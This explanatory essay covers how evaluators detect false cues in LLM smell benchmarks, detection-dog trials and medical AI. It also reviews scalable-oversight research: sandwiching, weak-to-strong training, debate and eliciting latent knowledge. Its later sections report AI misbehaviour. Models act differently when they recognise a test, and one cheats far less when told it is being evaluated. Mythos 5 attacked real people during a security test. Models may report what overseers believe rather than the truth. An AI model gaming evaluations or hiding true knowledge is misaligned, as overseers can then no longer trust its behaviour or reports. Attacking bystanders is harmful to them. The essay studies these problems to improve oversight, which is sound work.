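Language models can answer questions about smell without any sensor. *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (Makri, Minsky and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,010 questions of eight kinds, such as which of two molecules smells stronger or which food gives off a given set of compounds. The models answered each question twice, once with the molecules' names and once with their structures in SMILES, a text code in which ethanol is "CCO". A version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of 21 model configurations, scoring 64.4% with names.

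Every configuration did better with chemical names than with structures alone, by 2.4 to 18.9 percentage points and about 7 on average. Llama 3.3, an open model, had the largest gap, scoring 52.7% with names and 33.8% with only structures. Makri and colleagues take the differences as a sign that the models mostly recall what they have read. A model that has seen the sentence "vanillin smells of vanilla" can answer from the name without using any chemistry.

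Recall of names explains less of the best models' performance, since they kept more than 92% of their score when given structures instead of names. They still may not have reasoned from the structure. A model could first translate the structure's code into a name, or its training data could have included the code alongside a description of the smell, because the answers come from published sources. A better test would use molecules whose smell nobody has described and have a trained panel smell them, as the Principal Odor Map team did.

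In the questions about mixtures, models had to choose one of four degrees of similarity, and they took a shortcut by relying on how many ingredients two mixtures shared. For similar-smelling mixtures, accuracy was about 85% when they had many ingredients in common and close to zero when they had few.

### Dogs and their handlers

Police and armies use dogs to find drugs and explosives, but a handler has to decide whether the dog has signalled. Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer tested whether handlers' beliefs influence the alerts they report in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (2011). Eighteen teams each made eight short searches. The researchers told the handlers that in some searches a piece of paper marked the location of a target scent. There were no drugs or explosives in any of the searches, so every alert was false. The handlers reported 225 alerts in the 144 searches.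 Where there was a marker, they reported more alerts beside it than elsewhere.

These results don't show whether the dogs responded to their handlers or the handlers misread their dogs. *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* describes how a handler can unintentionally cue an alert or call one that the dog never gave. In *Insights from the field*, handlers say that a dog's response may be subtle and that they use context to interpret it. That context can include the handler's belief about where the drugs are.

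A dog's score also depends on its handler. *You Are Not My Handler!* tested nine dogs with two handlers. The dogs' sensitivity was significantly higher with the first handler, and three dogs did not work for the second. A certificate should therefore name the handler as well as the dog.

### Procedures that expose false cues

Evaluators can catch most of these faults by changing the test. Each change rules out some explanations of a high score but not others.

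| Procedure | What it can rule out | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Testing at new sites | Cues peculiar to one hospital or laboratory | Habits that many sites share |
| Splitting by date and device | Recognition of a batch, session or instrument | Cues that stay the same across dates and devices |
| Removing the signal and rescoring | A score that does not need the signal | A shortcut that disappears along with the signal |
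| Matched controls | The factors that the evaluator matched | Factors nobody thought of |
| Double blinding | Hints from people who know the answer | Hints in the samples, such as a handler's scent |
| Prospective trials | Tuning to old data, and accuracy that changes no decisions | Failures after equipment or patients change |

To test a model at a new site, the developers freeze it and another institution runs it on all its cases, including those the software rejects. Pooling data from several hospitals is not enough. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes networks for pneumonia and COVID-19 that had learned which hospital an X-ray came from. Suppose one hospital supplies 1,000 X-rays, 300 of them showing pneumonia, and another supplies 1,000 with 50 showing it. A network that recognises only the hospital will have an AUC of 0.72 on the pooled images. Within either hospital it will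 score 0.5, no better than chance, so evaluators should score each site separately.

A model that performs well at one hospital may not perform well at another. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, the researcher Haoran Zhang advises hospitals to train models on their own data when they have enough. But a model trained this way can learn shortcuts specific to that hospital, and these may stop working when the hospital buys a new scanner.

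**Dates and devices.** The evaluator keeps whole days, batches or instruments out of the training data. This is possible only if each class was recorded on several occasions. For gas sensors, Dennler and colleagues recommend presenting the gases in random order and measuring a reference gas at short intervals, which reveals drift directly. If a random order is impractical, they advise recording several batches of each gas.

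In **signal removal**, the evaluator hides the part of the data that should matter and checks whether accuracy falls to chance. Running the original network on altered images tests what that network uses, though it may also fail only because the images are unlike those it was trained on. The evaluator can instead train a new network on the altered images to test what information is left in them. Gichoya's filtering experiments trained new networks, so they cannot show which cue the original networks relied on. The alteration can also add a cue. For example, a mask cut around the lungs leaves their outline visible.

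**Matched controls.** To test a network that predicts sex from retinal photographs, an evaluator could pair each woman with a man of the same age, photographed at the same clinic in the same month with the same camera. The score is the share of pairs in which the network gives the woman the higher probability of being female. A network that relied only on differences between cameras would fall to 50%.

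In a double-blind dog trial, an assistant hides the samples according to a random list and leaves. Neither the handler nor the person scoring the search knows where the samples are, and some searches contain none. The handler should know this will happen, because otherwise they may keep searching until the dog does something they can call an alert.

In a prospective trial, researchers fix the model, the alarm threshold and the main outcome in advance, then randomly choose which doctors or patients get the AI's result. The trial can only show an effect on the outcomes it measures. The two ECG trials counted diagnoses, so they showed that doctors found more weak hearts, not that patients benefited.

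### Does a validated prediction need an explanation?

A prediction that nobody can explain is easiest to justify using when another test can confirm it. When a network raises an alarm about an ECG, the doctor orders an ultrasound scan, and a false alarm mostly means an unnecessary scan and some worry. Doctors have long accepted not knowing why something works, and they prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

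A rule requiring explanations could also do harm, because the available ones are often poor. Bollmann and colleagues cite evidence that heat maps can look plausible even when the network is untrained. A hospital that accepts such a map as an explanation may skip tests that would have found a real fault.

However, validation covers only the tested conditions, and knowing the cue helps to predict where the model will fail. An engineer who knows that a gas classifier depends on the sensors' resting level can predict trouble as the sensors age without another year of data. Explanations can also turn a hidden cue into one that people can check. Bollmann and colleagues describe a study that extracted six recognisable ECG signs of a weak heart from a model, including low voltage and abnormal Q waves. After cardiologists learned these signs, their accuracy rose from 62.9% to 73.9%, which suggests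 that at least part of what the model used was already visible to people.

Evaluators should demand more explanation when errors take longer to come to light. When software flags a weak heart from an ECG, the result can be checked within days or weeks if the doctor follows up. Reassuring results usually go unchecked, and makers of the software approved in the United States have to warn that a negative result does not rule out a weak heart. If software predicts from a retinal image that a patient will have a heart attack within five years, the prediction takes five years to check, and by then the clinic may have changed its cameras. A good score on old data is not enough evidence in such cases.

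But an experiment can establish whether a cue comes from the patient or from the recording, and that is often enough for the evaluator, even without a full account of the mechanism. Dennler's team could discover what was wrong with their classifier without interpreting it, by scoring it on data from before the gas was released. For the retina, a clinic could photograph the same people with two different cameras and see whether the predictions change.

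## What carries over to AI systems that outperform their evaluators

An evaluator can have every sense a task requires and still lack the knowledge, skill or time to judge the result. Someone who asks an AI system for medical advice can read the answer but may not be able to tell whether it is right. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems that are better than they are at a task. Several of these methods resemble tests that doctors and remote-sensing scientists already use, so the record of those tests helps predict where the methods will fail.

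### Sandwiching a model between novices and experts

In Stringer's pregnancy study, novices worked with an AI, and an early scan supplied the right answer. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a similar test for language models, called "sandwiching". Researchers pick a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group then tries to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help. The test is meant for "fuzzy" tasks such as health advice, where no simple rule can score an answer. A game like Go does not qualify, because its rules determine who won.

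*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a simplified version with an Anthropic chatbot of the time. One group of people answered 100 multiple-choice exam questions, many of them on specialised subjects. Another group answered 100 questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Both groups could question the chatbot in any way they liked. The study used published figures in place of experts.

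| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the chatbot | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the chatbot, weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

With the chatbot's help, one person closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on the exam questions, and 63% on the stories. The expert figure for the exams is only a guess at how a committee of specialists would do. The study was also small, and Bowman and colleagues left out one of the five people in each group because that person did too well unaided. The researchers revealed the right answer after each question, so people could learn which ways of questioning the chatbot worked. Overseers of a system that outperforms everyone would not get that feedback.

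Voting helped much more with the stories than with the exams. This may be because people could search the story for a quotation or name the chatbot had mentioned, but had no source to consult on the exams. If four people accept the same false claim from the same chatbot, a vote will not correct it. High confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since 19% of the answers were wrong on the 84 exam questions where the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%.

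Cotra thinks a method that has worked for people at several levels of ability has a good chance of working on a model slightly better than the best people. A commenter on the proposal was less hopeful and compared the novice and the model to a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract. The owner doesn't know the law, and the lawyer doesn't know exactly what the owner wants. The commenter argued that even after centuries of people working with lawyers, an owner who knows the law will still usually get a better contract than one who doesn't.

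Results may also not hold outside the test that produced them. The Tanager-1 satellite detected every methane release it assessed in an Arizona test, but it probably misses many leaks in ordinary use. Sandwiching has a different limit. It requires experts who are better than the model, so it can be used on fewer tasks as AI improves.

### Training on labels from a weaker supervisor

The networks that look for methane in EMIT's images learned from outlines that people had drawn, and they still found 157 plumes that NASA's analysts had overlooked. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this effect in language models at OpenAI. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor:

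1. Train a small model on correct answers, and have it label new examples.
2. Train a large model on those labels, mistakes included.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The result is the share of the performance gap that the large model recovers:

gap recovered = (large model's score with weak labels − small model's score) / (large model's score with correct answers − small model's score)

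If the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 75% when trained on the small model's labels and 90% when trained on correct answers, the large model has recovered 15 of the 30 points, or half the gap. A large model that only copied the small model's answers would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered by plain training |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest models |
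| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

The last task is the closest to how companies train chatbots, and it had the worst result.

The large models had copied some of their supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues could tell by counting how often the two gave the same answer. For yes-or-no questions,

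agreement = supervisor's accuracy − share where only the large model is wrong + share where both are wrong

A large model can agree with its supervisor more often than the supervisor is right only if the supervisor shares more than half of the large model's errors. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of questions, the large model is right on 80%, and they agree on 80%. Then, per 100 questions, the large model makes 20 errors and the supervisor shares 15 of them. Burns's team often found agreement noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy. Encouragingly, the largest models copied fewer errors than smaller ones did.

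The team then also rewarded the large model during training for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest model, the typical share recovered on the language questions rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The change did not help on every task, and it strengthens whatever the large model already tends to answer, so it could entrench a mistake that the supervisor's labels would have corrected.

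Later work found similar limits. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that on an image-recognition test, the share recovered fell steadily as the gap between supervisor and student widened. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the quality of the weak supervisor and to training the strong student too long on the supervisor's labels. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. The assumptions matter because a badly trained student can also disagree with its supervisor without being better.

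The experiments use a small model as an imperfect stand-in for a person, and they may make the problem look easier than it will be for two reasons. Burns and colleagues expect future models to represent human behaviour in detail, which could make human errors easier to copy than a small model's. Their large models had also learned from text in which people perform these tasks well, and nobody can supply such examples for a task that no person does well.

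### Debate before a judge who has not read the story

A satellite analyst judges a gas plume from a map that software has computed. In a debate, the judge also sees only part of the evidence, but two AI systems with opposite aims choose what to show. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Two copies of a language model read the story and argued for one answer each over three rounds, before a judge who had not read the story.

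For comparison, the team tested "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. All the models could quote from the story, and software marked quotations that matched the text as verified.

| Judge's information | AI judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the whole story scored about 92%. Guessing would score 50%.

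When Khan and colleagues selected arguments for persuasiveness, AI judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate with a single adviser. In debates, better arguing helped the side with the right answer more. A single adviser became relatively better at defending wrong answers, with no opponent to object. Human judges in debates were also fairly good at judging when they were right. They answered about two-thirds of the questions with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those answers were correct.

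Relying on a single adviser has become more dangerous with newer models. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models persuaded unsure people of true and false claims equally well. False claims were relatively less persuasive only to people already confident of the truth. People gave 21% of first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong, so only about 12% of first answers were both confident and right.

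Khan's result depends on the verified quotations, which give the judge parts of the story that neither debater can alter, much as a flow meter gives methane researchers a number that no analyst can influence. Without them, as the paper acknowledges, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was that they had read the story. A model that reasons better than its judge could make an argument whose flaw the judge cannot understand even after the opponent points it out.

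*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises a proof that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can settle questions far too complex to work out alone. The judge doesn't need to check the whole argument if the opponent can always find the faulty step. Real debaters do not play perfectly, though. In Khan's debates, the most common cause of human judges' errors was a weak case from the debater with the right answer, usually because of badly chosen quotations.

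*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games, including debate and a search for hidden faults in code. The study measured the gap in ability between the supervisor and the supervised system on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points behind can expect to win about one game in eleven. Debate worked best at a given gap, but success fell in all four games as the supervised system grew stronger.

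Judges with prior opinions are also harder to help than judges who have not read a story. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate, which still left 42% of judgements wrong. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy went from 51% to 58%, but its significance test for that change gives a *p*-value of 1.0, which is no evidence of an effect. Weaker AI models did not correct themselves, which is a problem for plans to replace human judges with cheaper AI ones.

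### Reporting the truth or what a person would believe

A network that learns from a doctor's labels may copy the doctor's errors because it has no better information. A more capable system might have better information and still give the doctor's answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit.

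ARC gives the example of a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. Engineers use it to choose actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the footage shows happy people whatever is happening. To predict that footage, the model may have to represent the tampering, but nothing on the screen reveals it. ARC calls training a model to report such facts "eliciting latent knowledge."

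The obvious approach is to ask the model questions and reward answers that match a person's. Imagine applying it to a methane detector, with an analyst's verdicts on 1,000 images as the labels. Compare a model that always reports the truth with one that always predicts what the analyst would say:

| Training data | Errors counted against the truthful model | Errors counted against the model that predicts the analyst |
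|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images, with the analyst wrong on 20 | 20 | 0 |
| The 980 images that the analyst got right | 0 | 0 |
| Those 980, plus 20 metered releases that the analyst would get wrong | 0 | 20 |

In the first row, training favours the model that predicts the analyst. Removing the wrong labels only makes that model tie with one that reports the truth. The blog Astral Codex Ten makes the same point in explaining ARC's report. Even with a perfect list of answers, the AI has no reason to tell people the truth rather than what they think is true.

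The last row suggests a remedy: adding cases where the evaluator knows the truth from a source that would have surprised the person. Christiano and colleagues consider a series of richer datasets and argue that none solves the problem in general. For example, a model trained on the last row could learn to predict what an analyst with a flow meter would say. That prediction would be right at the test site, but over an ordinary oil field with no meter, the model might go back to giving the analyst's verdict. ARC sees the core difficulty as translating between the AI's picture of the world and a person's, since the AI may not represent the world in terms that people use.

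ARC looks for methods that would work in the worst case, so its argument does not show that ordinary training usually goes wrong. In Burns's experiments, large models copied only some of their supervisors' errors.

Evaluators can also test directly for information missing from a model's output, as Banerjee's team did when it recovered patients' race from a network trained to diagnose disease. They could apply the same method to a methane detector by releasing metered amounts of gas over ground containing minerals that the detector can mistake for methane. If a new final layer separated gas from mineral where the detector's ordinary output did not, the detector's earlier layers held information missing from that output. This method still requires some cases with known answers.

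### Models that recognise a test

The weakest point of the comparison with the senses is that an AI model, unlike a gas plume, may behave differently when someone is measuring it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before companies release them, reports in its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some of this decline has been faster than AISI expected. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

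A model can consider whether it is being tested without behaving differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness (recognising a test) from evaluation invariance (behaving the same way whether or not it is being tested). Anthropic's automated audits look for internal signs that a model treats a situation as a test and lets this shape a substantive choice. They found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, these figures do not show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

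An evaluator can measure the effect by running the same task with and without a cue that it is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task on which Anthropic's models tend to cheat, adding one sentence that identified it as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. An evaluator who tested Fable 5.2 only with the sentence included would have measured about a fifth of the rate found without it. peralice calls the result tentative because the work took a couple of days and covered a single task. The 34% may also be too low, because the model could sometimes have recognised the test without being told.

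Models also make the opposite mistake. During an AISI security test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that re-created the situation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour in a test seriously even when the model seems to think that nothing is real.

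Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret if the model can tell it is being tested. The physicists at LIGO dealt with a similar problem by hiding fake signals in ordinary data, which worked because the analysts could not tell fake from real. People evaluating an AI would need test tasks that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary work, and these become harder to design as models get better at spotting inconsistencies. The alternative is to observe the ordinary work. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI lists monitoring during training, monitoring of models in use inside the company and simulated deployment alongside its fixed tests. Monitoring real work avoids an artificial setting, but there is no known answer to check against, so the people or programs reading the records have to recognise misconduct themselves.

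### Work with no meter, blank or later outcome

Many open-ended tasks have no equivalent of a metered gas release or an early pregnancy scan. Suppose a government asks an AI to plan a reform of its health service. No laboratory can prepare a plan known to be 7 out of 10 in quality, or a "blank" that looks like a real plan but that everyone agrees has no merit. The reform's outcome may take ten years to appear, and by then it will also depend on elections, budgets and epidemics.

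The lack of a reference also makes disagreement hard to interpret. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) asks what an overseer should do when a system trained with scalable oversight appears to be misbehaving. The system may be wrong, or it may have detected something the overseer missed. A spectral fit can help settle such a disagreement about a methane plume, but a health minister who disagrees with an AI system has no comparable test.

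Some researchers are more optimistic, because large tasks contain many small claims that people can check. With a health plan, for example, people can look up the cited figures, repeat the calculations and run the software. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) works out what a person can conclude from such checks without understanding how the AI works. The guarantee depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person does the check incorrectly. If the first happens at most 20% of the time and the second at most 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 30% of the time. It survives five independent checks at most 0.3⁵ of the time, or about once in 400.

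An evaluator can estimate those two rates by planting known errors in a piece of work and counting how many the reviewers catch. The result also gives an estimate of how many real errors remain. If reviewers find 18 of 20 planted errors and 45 real ones, their detection rate is 90%, which suggests there are 45 / 0.9 = 50 real errors, with five still undiscovered.

This approach suits code and mathematics well. It has three weaknesses elsewhere:

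- Checks can share a blind spot. If all five rely on the same faulty database, the last four add almost nothing.
- Correct parts can make a bad whole. Every figure in the health plan may be accurate while the plan ignores the shortage of nurses. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that step-by-step supervision has worked mainly in mathematics and programming, where steps have checkable answers, and that open-ended work by AI agents often lacks them.
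- Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. If reviewers catch real errors only half as often, at 45%, then finding 45 implies a total of 100, and 55 remain instead of five.

Evaluators can reduce the last problem by planting mistakes from earlier AI work that reviewers missed at first and someone found later. Because reviewers have already missed them once, these mistakes make a harder test than invented ones. The test will still not include any kind of mistake that nobody has ever found.
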